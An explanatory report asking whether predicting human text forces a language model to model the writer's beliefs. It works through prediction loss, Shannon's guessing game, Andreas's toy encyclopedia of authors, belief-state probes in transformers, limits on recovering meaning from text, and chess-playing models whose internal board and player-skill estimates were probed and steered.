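# Whether predicting human text requires modelling the writer's mind

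## What the question is and how prediction is scored

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text, given the text so far. Developers train these programs on very large collections of writing, most of it by people, and what people write depends partly on what they believe and want. Some people therefore argue that a program that predicts writing well enough must model the writer's mind. Others make the stronger claim that the program must run something like that mind, and may end up with something like an agent inside it.

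Take this made-up diary entry, which stops just before a word:

> Everyone at the table praised the soup. I smiled and kept eating. Later my sister asked what I had honestly made of it, and I told her it was

Most readers would expect "awful" or "bland" here, even though "delicious" often appears near soup and praise. They infer an opinion that the entry never states, because they take the smile as politeness and expect the sister to hear the truth. An opinion like this is a latent variable, a fact that shapes the text without appearing in it. A predictor that has some stand-in for it will predict the next word better. The size of the improvement can be calculated, but what kind of stand-in the predictor needs is much harder to settle.

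### Loss, in bits

Models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. On ordinary web text, tokens averaged a little under five characters in the four models compared in *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025). At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The score, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next, averaged over the text. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A token given probability 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, one given 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits, and one given 1/1024 has a loss of 10 bits. (Natural logarithms give nats; a nat is about 1.44 bits.) Training repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to lower the loss.

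Write p for the true distribution of the next token, meaning the proportions in which writers who had got this far would go on, and q for the model's distribution. Then

expected loss = H(p) + D(p‖q)

where H(p) = −Σ p log₂ p is the entropy of the text at that point and D(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q) is the divergence between the true distribution and the predicted one. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) reads the training loss in just this way. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. So the entropy is a floor, and everything above the floor is the model's own error.

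Suppose that the soup entry has only two possible continuations, "awful" and "wonderful", and that three in four writers who had written it would continue with "awful".

| Probability the model gives "awful" | Entropy | Divergence | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/4 (soup and praise suggest "wonderful") | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.60 bits |
| 1/2 (no idea) | 0.81 | 0.19 | 1.00 bit |
| 3/4 (matches the writers) | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 bits |

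Suppose that two pages earlier the writer complained about coriander, and that the soup was full of it. Among writers with that history, say, 15 in 16 continue with "awful". The lowest possible average loss is then 0.34 bits. A model that still gives "awful" a probability of 3/4 averages 0.51 bits, so using the complaint from two pages earlier can improve its average score at this word by at most 0.18 bits (calculated before rounding).

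The floor on the loss for a word depends on how much earlier text the predictor may use. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) gives the general result that, with n tokens of context, the lowest possible loss is the conditional entropy of the next token given those n tokens, which falls as n grows. But nobody has direct access to the true distribution p for real text. As *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out, the loss on a given word does not reveal how much of it is inherent uncertainty and how much is the model's error. Separating the two would require asking people.

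### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon asked a person to guess a passage they had never seen, one letter at a time. After a wrong guess, he gave the correct letter and they went on to the next. The alphabet had 27 symbols, counting the space. In one passage of 129 symbols, the guesser got 89 right. Most of the errors came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where, Shannon wrote, "the line of thought has more possibility of branching out".

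To convert guesses into bits, Shannon changed the rules so that the guesser kept going until the letter was right, and he recorded the number of tries. Of 102 symbols, 79 were guessed correctly on the first try and 8 on the second. An identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could rebuild the passage from these numbers alone. The numbers therefore contain all the information in the letters, and they take few bits to write down because most of them are 1. If qᵢ is the share of letters guessed correctly on the i-th try, the entropy per letter is at most −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ and at least Σ i(qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i.

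Shannon ran this experiment on a hundred samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. With no context, the lower and upper bounds were 3.19 and 4.03 bits per letter (27 equally likely symbols would give about 4.75). With about 100 letters of context, they were 0.6 and 1.3. He warned of considerable sampling error, and his proof of the lower bound holds only for an ideal predictor, which no human is.

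Shannon's experiment also had only one subject, his wife, according to *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019). Ren and colleagues repeated the game online with 683 people, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. They estimated about 1.22 bits per character by extending a fitted curve to unlimited context. The lowest upper bound they measured directly was 1.41, at 70 characters of context, and participants could have looked the sentences up. Still, the two experiments gave similar results, and they show that predictability can be measured and that people predict better with more context, at least up to 100 characters.

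### How far the entropy keeps falling

Shannon suspected that structure across paragraphs and chapters would lower his figure further, but no human guesser could read enough text to check. Scheibner and colleagues ran the game on four language models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters, using long documents from a cleaned collection of web pages, and plotted the loss per character against the amount of preceding text. At 100 characters, the loss was within Shannon's bounds. It kept falling slowly up to about 10,000 characters, the most they could measure, with no sign of levelling off. Wikipedia articles gave similar results, but poems were harder to predict throughout and seemed to reach a plateau.

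A model's loss is only an upper bound on the entropy. But three of the four models gave almost identical results beyond 1,000 characters, which suggests that the curve doesn't mainly reflect the quirks of individual models.

Scheibner and colleagues consider two ways that text 10,000 characters away could help a predictor. Distant parts of a text may depend on each other directly, or the whole text may share a latent variable that the model estimates more precisely as it reads. The data don't show that this variable is the writer's mind. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) explains the same slow decline as shrinking uncertainty about a hidden grammar. In *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026), the hidden variable is a setting, such as friends in a bar, which makes "beer" and "wine" more likely. Topic, format and a recurring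 surname would all lower the curve without involving anyone's beliefs. Scheibner and colleagues also note that if one shared variable explained the whole decline, the uncertainty remaining once its value is fixed would have to be under half a bit per character.

Lengthening the context also brings diminishing returns. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted the early part of the decline with a power law, on simple machine-written stories and on Wikipedia text. By their exponents (0.325 and 0.265), each doubling of the context removes about a fifth of the remaining gap in the stories and about a sixth in Wikipedia. A model can use a distant clue only after it has seen enough text to tell the correlation from noise. When Scheibner and colleagues trained a model, its loss settled quickly at short contexts but fell much more slowly at long ones. Remembering the coriander would improve prediction from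 the start of training, but a model may take a long time to learn to do it, or never learn.

### Pretraining and what comes after it

Everything so far describes pretraining, the first stage, in which the model only predicts existing text. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. OLMo 2 1B, one of the four above, shows the usual sequence. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained it on 4 trillion tokens, then trained it more briefly on selected text. The institute then made the assistant version through post-training, which had three stages. It trained the model on example answers, then on pairs of answers with one marked as better, and finally by reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check.

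The distinction matters because the argument about writers' minds is about pretraining, which trains q to match what people would write next. Once training also rewards good answers, the model's probabilities are no longer just estimates of what people would write, and a fact about an assistant may not result from predicting human text at all.

### The argument in four steps

The argument runs as follows.

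1. What people write depends on their mental states.
2. Lower loss therefore rewards tracking those states.
3. The best way to track them is to simulate the writer.
4. Simulating an agent puts agent-like structure inside the predictor.

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) formalizes the first step. It describes a population of agents with beliefs B and desires D. Each agent forms an intention I that fits its B and D, and the intention produces an utterance U. The training data contain only the utterances. Many of the writers disagree with one another, but each document is mostly coherent because one person with one set of beliefs wrote it. Andreas notes that some text comes from automated processes and that some human text serves no particular intention. These exceptions narrow the first step but don't weaken it much.

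The second step follows from the formula, within limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) states it strongly in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, writing that the model "is being asked to model what you were thinking", and cites Ilya Sutskever's remark that text is a shadow of the processes that cause it. But the loss rewards tracking a thought only to the extent that the thought changes the next-token probabilities and can be inferred from the earlier text. If the diarist's dislike of the soup left no trace before the missing word, it is part of the entropy, and no model can recover it. The step also concerns only what training rewards, and a network of limited size may for a long time improve more easily by learning spelling or stock phrases.

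The trouble starts with the third step. The loss depends only on q, so any method that arrives at the right probabilities scores equally well. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes this precise with the predictive sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that determines the next-token probabilities. A model that has such a summary and converts it correctly into probabilities reaches the lowest possible loss, whatever other information it has discarded. For the soup, the probability that this writer complains here would be enough, and no part of the model would need to taste anything.

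A defender of the third step can reply that the summary has to serve for only one word, while the diary goes on for two hundred pages. A separate number for each occasion soon adds up to a lot to store, whereas a few beliefs and wants could generate all of them. That is a decent argument for representing the writer's mental states compactly, but not yet for simulating the writer's thinking. Networks can also use methods stranger than either. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes Anthropic researchers' analysis of how the company's model Claude predicts line breaks. A typist breaks a line on seeing that it is full. Claude, whose training rewarded correct predictions without specifying a method, represents the character count along helical curves in a six-dimensional space and compares positions by rotating the curves.

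The fourth step depends on what "simulate" means. A comment on Yudkowsky's essay quotes a definition by the pseudonymous writer janus, who applies "simulator" to any model trained to predict its data, because repeatedly sampling from its probabilities produces new text. Every base model simulates writers in this weak sense, but we can't infer from this whether it contains agents. The fourth step needs a stronger sense, in which the model reproduces the writer's reasoning as it predicts the text. An argument that establishes the third step only in the weak sense therefore doesn't support the fourth.

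### Four grades of modelling the writer

"The model models the writer" can mean at least four things.

| Grade | What the predictor contains | In the soup entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word statistics | Which words tend to follow which, with no variable for the writer | After "honestly" and "I told her it was", complaints are common |
| Author inference | Estimates of facts about the writer | The writer is a fussy eater |
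| Mental-state model | A representation of what a person believes, wants or intends, used to predict what they write or do | The writer dislikes the soup, wants to spare the cook and trusts the sister |
| Step-by-step simulation | A process whose steps correspond to the steps of the writer's own thinking | The taste, the worry about the cook and the choice of a word, each computed in turn |

All four can produce "awful", so that completion alone can't distinguish them. If the cook asks the question instead of the sister, a predictor whose only variable is "fussy eater" still produces "awful", while one that represents the wish to spare the cook's feelings switches to "delicious". But a predictor using word statistics from a large enough collection of text would also switch, because people often say kind things to cooks. A behavioural test can distinguish the grades only when the situation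 is unlike anything in the training text, which is hard to guarantee with trillions of tokens.

*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind (2024)* describes an explicit mental-state model. People watched animations of a player who crosses a grid to collect one of four gems. The program lists possible combinations of the player's goal, beliefs and plan, works out what a player in each state would do, and shifts probability towards the combinations that fit the observed moves. The program does some planning on the player's behalf, so it is close to the fourth grade. It would reach that grade only if its steps corresponded to the player's own.

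Agent-like structure is separate from all four. The term here means internal parts that represent goals and options and choose among the options by their expected results. A predictor can record that the diarist wants to spare the cook without any part of it choosing anything for that reason.

### Probes and interventions

Since outputs alone don't clearly distinguish the grades, researchers also look at the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes at each token. A probe is a simple classifier, often a linear one, that a researcher trains to predict a fact from those numbers. To probe for the diarist's opinion, a researcher would run the model on many diaries by people whose taste in food is known, save the activations, train the probe on those from some of the diaries, and test it on the rest.

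A high score shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it. A network that only counts negative words will hold numbers that correlate with the writer's opinion, and the probe will find them because it was trained on the researcher's labels. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge caution in drawing conclusions from the mere presence of information in a network.

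The missing test is an intervention, in which the researcher changes the activations, by deleting a component or copying in values from another run, and checks whether the output changes as expected. The results often disagree with the probe's. *Decodability is Not Causality (2026)* compared components that affected both a probe and the model's output with components that affected only the probe. Deleting the shared components flipped the output substantially more than deleting the same number of probe-only or randomly chosen components. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa (2025)* found mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the object tokens' activations flipped the answer, although a probe could recover little of the count from them. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from those tokens very accurately, but swapping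 their activations no longer affected the answer. But an intervention alone shows only that a component matters, without showing what information it carries.

The two methods make a better case together, as in an early example that Andreas retells. In 2017 Radford and colleagues trained a small network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. They found a single unit whose value separated positive from negative reviews with 92 per cent accuracy. When they held that unit at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews accordingly. So the network both held the information and used it. The unit may have tracked the reviewer's opinion or only the tone of the words so far, and in product reviews the two almost always match.

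## An encyclopedia written by authors who disagree

It is hard to check what the writer of a real review believed. Andreas avoided this problem in an experiment by deciding in advance what every author believed. He imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, such as "cats are mammals" or "elephants are not small", and B-type authors believe a different set. O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the sets contradict each other. Each type writes roughly a third of the articles. Every article has one author and is a random list of propositions that author believes.

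Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small language model on them. The model was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and carries a hidden state, here a list of 512 numbers, from each token to the next. Markers showed where each article began and ended, but the training text did not label the author's type.

Of the articles that the trained network produced, 31 per cent fitted an A-type author, 33 per cent fitted a B-type author and 36 per cent fitted only an O-type author. Those are close to the proportions in the encyclopedia. A network that had learned only how common each proposition is would have mixed the sets in nearly every article. (If the sets don't overlap, ten propositions in a row would come from the same set about once in 500 articles.)

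Andreas then trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the fifth token, and it recovered the author's type for 98 per cent of held-out articles. To check that the network used this information, he started the network from the average hidden state for A-type articles. It generated A-type propositions 89 per cent of the time, and the remaining samples were O-type.

### How good a guess is possible

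Andreas doesn't report what a perfect predictor would score, but the set-up is simple enough to work it out. This report's calculation assumes that the sets A and B are the same size and share no propositions, and that each proposition in an article is drawn independently.

An A-type author then writes an A-proposition every time, and an O-type author does so half the time. A run of k A-propositions rules out a B-type author, and an O-type author would produce such a run with probability 2⁻ᵏ. So

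P(A-type | k A-propositions) = 1/(1 + 2⁻ᵏ)

| A-propositions so far (and no others) | Probability of an A-type author | Probability that the next is an A-proposition | Loss if it is, in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 5/6 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 4/5 | 9/10 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 32/33 | 65/66 | 0.02 |
| 9 | 512/513 | 1025/1026 | 0.001 |

The last column covers only the choice between the two sets, because every predictor has the same loss on which proposition is picked within a set. A predictor that ignores the author loses 1 bit on each choice, or 10 bits per article. One that infers the author loses about 1.6 bits in total on an A-type article, since its loss per proposition soon becomes almost a full bit lower. On an O-type article it does slightly worse than the predictor that ignores the author (11.6 bits), because its prior puts most of the probability on authors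 who keep to one set. Averaged over the three types, its loss is 4.9 bits per article, compared with 10 for the predictor that ignores the author.

After five propositions, an ideal observer would misjudge only the 1 in 16 O-type authors whose propositions had all come from one set, so it would name the right type 97.9 per cent of the time. If each token stood for a whole proposition, the network's 98 per cent was about the highest accuracy possible.

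This is good evidence of author inference, but the authors are very simple. They have no goals and do no reasoning, and "believing A" just means drawing from list A. To predict them perfectly, a network needs to track whether both kinds of proposition have appeared and, if only one has, how many times. An observer can describe that as a judgement about the author or as a count, and the predictions are the same either way.

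### From toy authors to real ones

To move from the toy example to real text, Andreas replaces the lists of propositions with beliefs, desires and intentions, a framework he borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman. A belief is a probability distribution over possible states of the world, and desires are a ranking of possible future states. An agent updates its belief based on the results of its actions, and an utterance is an action meant to tell somebody something.

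He gives the example of a language model continuing a text that begins "The best evidence that rutabegas are". Grammar and general knowledge are enough to predict the next word. But if that word turns out to be "sentient", then to continue plausibly the model has to estimate what else a person with that odd opinion would believe, even though hardly anyone in the training data holds it.

He claims that the language models of 2022 sometimes infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of the people it mentions. He also claims that these representations causally affect what the model writes next, as a person's state of mind affects what the person writes. His definitions of these mental states are modest. Roughly, a belief is a part of an agent's state that carries a lot of information about its past observations, and a desire is a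 part that is independent of those observations but informative about its actions. By these definitions, a language model that is imitating an author has beliefs in the same sense that a robot's mapping software does.

In Andreas's view, the model as a whole has no such beliefs. The encyclopedia network's articles contradict one another. The network samples an opening proposition without first selecting an author. That proposition makes some authors more likely than others, which constrains the rest of the article.

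Andreas's clearest evidence from real text is the sentiment unit in Radford's review network. Product reviews resemble the encyclopedia, because reviewers contradict one another while each review is mostly coherent. When Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value, the generated reviews sometimes also kept to a topic, such as a pair of trousers, although their grammar was often poor. So a network can represent something about the writer's attitude before it has mastered syntax. But conveying a favourable or unfavourable opinion is a very simple intention, and the unit doesn't show that the network represents the reviewer's reasons for it. Andreas also gives a counterexample from a version of GPT-3, a passage that no author with coherent beliefs would write. Its narrator never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, yet remembers that she always made it for them.

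### Belief states

The calculation for the encyclopedia is a special case of a general result about hidden Markov models. In such a model, a source of text is always in one of several hidden states, and at each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, both with fixed probabilities. A reader who knows those probabilities but sees only the tokens can predict as well as possible by keeping a probability for each hidden state and updating these with every token. This list of probabilities for the hidden states is called a belief state. The belief is the reader's estimate of the source's state, and the source itself need not have any beliefs.

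If η is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, then after a token x the new one is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where the entry of T⁽ˣ⁾ in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. The bold 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) give a small example in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A source with three hidden states emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. A reader who joins at an unknown point should give 0 and 1 equal probability before reading any tokens. The same is true after reading "01", when the random bit must come next, and after reading "10", when the next token is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. These three belief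 states give the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. After "01" and the random bit, a 0 is certain, whereas after "10" and another 0, a 1 is certain. A reader who merged the three would predict less accurately one token later. In total, this source has seven belief states, although it has only three hidden states.

The number of belief states can be infinite. If articles could go on forever, a run of A-propositions would raise the probability of an A-type author through 2/3, 4/5, 8/9, 16/17 and so on. It would never reach 1, and each value would give a slightly different prediction. Predicting three types of author, who never change, would therefore require infinitely many belief states. Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three tokens. If each belief state is plotted as a point in a triangle whose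 corners represent certainty about one hidden state, the reachable points form a fractal.

Predicting can be harder than generating, because an A-type author needs only one list, while the predictor needs both lists and a running estimate of which one is in use. This complicates the third step of the argument about writers' minds, that the best way to predict writers is to simulate them. The ideal predictor weighs many possible writers, which no individual writer has to do. That doesn't refute the third step, because the predictor still has to work out what each candidate would write. A lookup table is enough for this in the toy cases, but real people might require something like simulation.

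### Belief states inside transformers

This doesn't guarantee that a trained network computes belief states, so Shai and colleagues tested it by training small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on text from such processes. For Mess3, they fitted a linear map from the last layer's 64 activations at each token to the correct belief state, and the fitted points formed the fractal. The fractal became sharper during training, and it still appeared when they fitted the map on a fifth of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled which belief state was paired with which input, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

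They also used a process that emits two random bits and then a third bit fixed by whether the first two differ. This process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. The distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between the correct belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). So the network kept distinctions that matter only for later tokens. The whole pattern appeared only when the researchers combined all the layers.

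There is a theoretical reason to expect this, but it is weaker for transformers than for LSTMs. An LSTM carries information about the past only in its hidden state, so optimal prediction requires that state to hold everything in the past that bears on the future. A transformer can also attend to earlier tokens. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), which describes how attention builds up the geometry, credits Shai and colleagues with showing that transformers "must" represent the whole distribution over futures. Shai and colleagues were more careful, and called the implication for transformers "much less obvious". They also mention a transformer with hand-set weights that solves the two-bit task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Low loss therefore doesn't strictly require the neat geometry, though training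 tends to produce it.

Shai and colleagues didn't test whether their networks used the belief states, but later work did. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, for example, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on exchanges between two simple automata that responded to each other's output. The networks kept a separate belief state for each automaton. When the researchers replaced one belief state with one from a different exchange, the prediction moved about 98 per cent of the way to the correct prediction for the new state, although this didn't work for every process they tried.

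Keeping the estimates separate saves a lot of space. In a five-player version of the game of telephone, one joint distribution over all the players' states would need 59,048 dimensions, while separate distributions need only 40. With three to five players, the trained networks used close to the number of dimensions that separate distributions need. A reader of a long dialogue could save effort in the same way by keeping one estimate per speaker. The saving can vanish when part of the exchange is missing, as when someone reads only one side of a correspondence. In another experiment, hiding one automaton's output raised the number of dimensions an ideal predictor needs from 8 to about 22.

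Such separate components do not show that a network has found agents. Ehrlich and colleagues call their automata agents, but the automata have no goals, only memory and rules for responding. They also prove that any joint sequence, even one that nobody would attribute to agents, can be described as the output of components that respond to each other.

Large models trained on ordinary text can form belief states too. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the language models had probably never seen them. Linear probes recovered the correct belief states, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for each combination of language model and process. When the researchers inserted a different belief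 state, the language models' predictions shifted to match it.

This evidence has two limitations. First, Qwen3.5-9B, one of the larger models, typically predicted only about as well as a predictor that uses the last three to five letters, so its output didn't make full use of the information the probes found. Second, a belief state includes the next-token probabilities, and changes to that component might account for the interventions' effect on the predictions. Balcells and colleagues found that they could change the rest of the belief state separately, but they didn't determine whether that part affects later predictions.

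Natural text is harder to study because nobody knows the correct belief state for a real document. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, avoided this problem by having a language model write ordinary prose while he pushed its activations in one of eight directions, arranged in a ring. A hidden process kept each direction for about 20 tokens on average, then moved to a neighbouring one. He trained a second, small transformer on the text alone. A probe on this transformer identified the current direction correctly 57.7 per cent of the time, compared with 76.2 per cent for an ideal observer with full access to the first model. The R² for the whole belief state was 0.49.

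This test is the most lifelike of these and has the weakest result. Most of that score didn't depend on learning the hidden process. Jerpelea trained a control network on text where the directions changed in no particular order, and it reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Recent words are often enough to identify the current direction, so the clearest benefit of learning how the directions follow one another is the remaining 0.08.

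The researchers put the hidden variable in these experiments themselves. Zhang et al. studied real text in *What Should Embeddings Embed?* and found that large language models encode the mixture of topics in a document. *I Predict Therefore I Am* gives a theoretical reason to expect such results. If hidden concepts generate the text, then under fairly mild conditions next-word training produces representations that approximate the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities given the text. But the theorem applies to any hidden concept that shapes the text, whether it is a topic or a belief.

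### What the words leave out

A different objection is that the text itself may not contain enough information about what its writer meant. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this in 2020 with a thought experiment in which an octopus listens in on two people talking over an undersea cable. It picks up every word but never sees the world the speakers share. Bender and Koller argue that it can't learn what the words mean, because meaning depends on that world and on what the speakers intend.

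Like the octopus, the encyclopedia network has had no contact with cats or elephants, yet it identifies the type of author about as well as possible. So the octopus argument, which is about knowing what words refer to, doesn't rule out inferring who is writing or what that person will write next.

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, turn the worry into a theorem about intended meaning. Let M be what the speaker means, U the words, and C the context, which speaker and listener share. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains when only the words are known is

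H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that remains even in context, and they assume that it is usually small. The other term is what the context adds to the words. If p is the best achievable probability of recovering the meaning from the words, and there is a finite list of possible meanings M, then

p ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(p)] / log₂(|M| − 1)

where H₂(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The bound holds for any system that has only the words, including a perfect learner with unlimited text.

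To apply the theorem to the encyclopedia (a calculation in neither paper), let M be the author's type and U the article so far. After one proposition, the ceiling is about 80 per cent, and the best possible guess is right 67 per cent of the time. After five propositions, which leave much less uncertainty, the figures are 98.4 and 97.9 per cent.

Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, so their bound limits what someone can recover from a lone utterance. A language model reading page 40 of a diary also has the previous 39 pages, and the theorem doesn't determine how much those pages reveal.

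Their tests on natural language also use single utterances. One uses about 905,000 lines of Chinese television subtitles, a fifth of which leave out a pronoun that viewers can infer from the scene. A small network had to recover the intended pronoun from the activations of three language models and three models that also process images. No model's activations let it do much better than a simple rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I". The rule is right 85 per cent of the time because most lines include the pronoun, but it gets only about a quarter of the missing ones right.

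The theoretical ceiling was about 93 per cent. As described, though, the calculation distinguishes only 13 forms, the 12 pronouns and the gap, so it ignores any clues in the rest of the sentence. For example, a question about whether somebody has chewing gum is probably addressed to "you". The experiment therefore shows that these models gained little from the rest of the sentence, but a reader of the whole sentence might be able to exceed 93 per cent.

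Television characters can also leave a lot unsaid because they are in the same room. Someone writing for strangers can't rely on a shared scene, so a cooperative writer will put the necessary context into the text. In the theorem's terms, I(M; C | U) should be smaller for an encyclopedia article than for a line of dialogue. Cheng and Cotterell accept a version of this point, and suggest that where models do infer meaning well, most of it is probably in the words themselves. They also discuss an older result that is harder to answer this way. Merrill and colleagues showed in 2021 that for some possible languages, even a perfect learner with unlimited text can't work out which expressions mean the same thing.

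In *The Need for an External Observer*, Corielli (2026) asks when text is a sufficient guide to a writer's circumstances, which include beliefs, goals and facts about the situation. He answers that it is sufficient when, given the text so far, the circumstances make no further difference to the next token. Otherwise, even an ideal predictor can be confidently wrong about a particular case.

His example uses a source that either alternates strictly between 0 and 1 or tosses a fair coin. If the coin tosses happen to alternate for a while, the predictor will give a high probability to the pattern continuing. The same thing happens with the encyclopedia. If an O-type author's first five propositions all come from A, the next one is equally likely to come from either set, but the ideal predictor gives A a probability of 65/66. That probability is correct given the evidence, because 32 out of 33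 authors with that opening are A-type and nothing in the article yet shows that this one isn't.

Corielli proves that outside information contradicting the text reverses the odds only when its reliability exceeds the probability of the wrong answer based on the text alone, which is 32/33 here. If an editor's note identified the author as O-type, and such notes were right 95 per cent of the time, an ideal predictor would still assign a 63 per cent probability to the A-type.

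More text in the encyclopedia would usually expose the exception, but some differences between writers would never show up. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) calls two states of the world linguistically equivalent if no text could distinguish them. For example, an author might privately believe everything in both sets but only write propositions from A. No number of articles would distinguish this author from a sincere A-type, and distinguishing them would not improve a predictor's predictions.

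## Chess records and the strength of the players

A chess player's strength affects nearly every move they make, and rating systems express it as a number. Lichess, a free chess site, raises a player's rating after a win and lowers it after a loss. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, give an average rating of 1525, with 5 per cent of players below 1000 and 10 per cent above 2000. The moves of a game form a line of text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Researchers can train a language model on the moves alone, then use the ratings to check whether the model has estimated the players' strength. As with the encyclopedia, researchers have a known answer to check against, but here real people wrote the text.

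Each move gives only a little evidence about a player's strength. Suppose weak players blunder on one move in 10 and strong players on one move in 30. One sound move hardly distinguishes them, but 30 sound moves in a row are about 8.5 times as likely to come from a strong player. To use this evidence, a model has to tell blunders from sound moves, and the text doesn't mark which are which. For example, whether capturing a pawn with the queen loses the game depends on where the other pieces are, which the text doesn't state either.

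### A model that sees only the moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two transformers on 16 million Lichess games, one with 8 layers and 25 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 50 million. They learned only to predict the next character, from a set of 32, without being given the rules, a board or the players' ratings. The larger model made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time and scored 64 per cent against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest level, rated roughly 1300. It was not replaying memorized games, since all 100 games that Karvonen sampled had departed from the training data by the tenth turn.

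Karvonen then trained linear probes to identify what stood on each square, with 13 possible answers (empty, or one of the twelve kinds of piece). The probes were right for 99.6 per cent of squares on the larger model, and for 74.7 per cent on an untrained network of the same design with random parameters. Always answering "empty" would be right at least half the time, because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty. If errors on different squares were independent, 99.6 per cent accuracy per square would mean that about 77 per cent of boards were completely correct.

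To test whether the model used this internal board, Karvonen chose a piece the model was about to move and subtracted the probe's direction for that piece from the activations, leaving the text unchanged. He then checked whether the model's next moves were legal on a board without the piece. The intervention raised the share of legal moves from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent. Without it, most of the illegal moves were moves of the missing piece.

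He first trained a probe to estimate White's rating between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. Most of the games had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so even a poor estimate was fairly close. He therefore switched to separating players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the 16-layer model and 88.6 per cent on the 8-layer model, compared with 69.3 and 70.2 per cent on the untrained versions.

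### Changing the model's estimate of skill

Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and over 2,000 between weak ones. The difference between the two averages is a skill vector. He added this vector to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, at every character while the model played against Stockfish's weakest level. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. Each figure below is the model's score over 5,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

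| Model and starting position | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The most informative test uses boards scrambled by twenty random moves. These moves are very poor, so a model that estimates strength from the moves so far should rate the players as very weak and predict more weak moves. Karvonen suggests that this is why the score fell to 16.7 per cent, and that adding the vector cancels the low estimate and restores much of the model's ability.

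He supports this by reporting that the skill probe classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 scrambled games as low-skill. That is weak evidence on its own, because the probe could give only two answers and had learned them from ordinary games. A reader commenting on Karvonen's first write-up, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, also offered a rival explanation, that random moves might simply bring any two opponents closer to an even contest. Karvonen checked this by having Stockfish level 2 play level 0, and the stronger side scored 81.2 per cent both with and without 20 random moves.

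Scrambled positions might still be harder for a network that learned from human games than for Stockfish. That could explain why the score recovered to only 43.2 per cent rather than 69.6, but it doesn't easily explain why a vector taken from ordinary games more than doubled the score. A vector taken from the skill probe worked almost as well, raising the score to 42.2 per cent, so the direction that carries information about the players' ratings also affects the moves.

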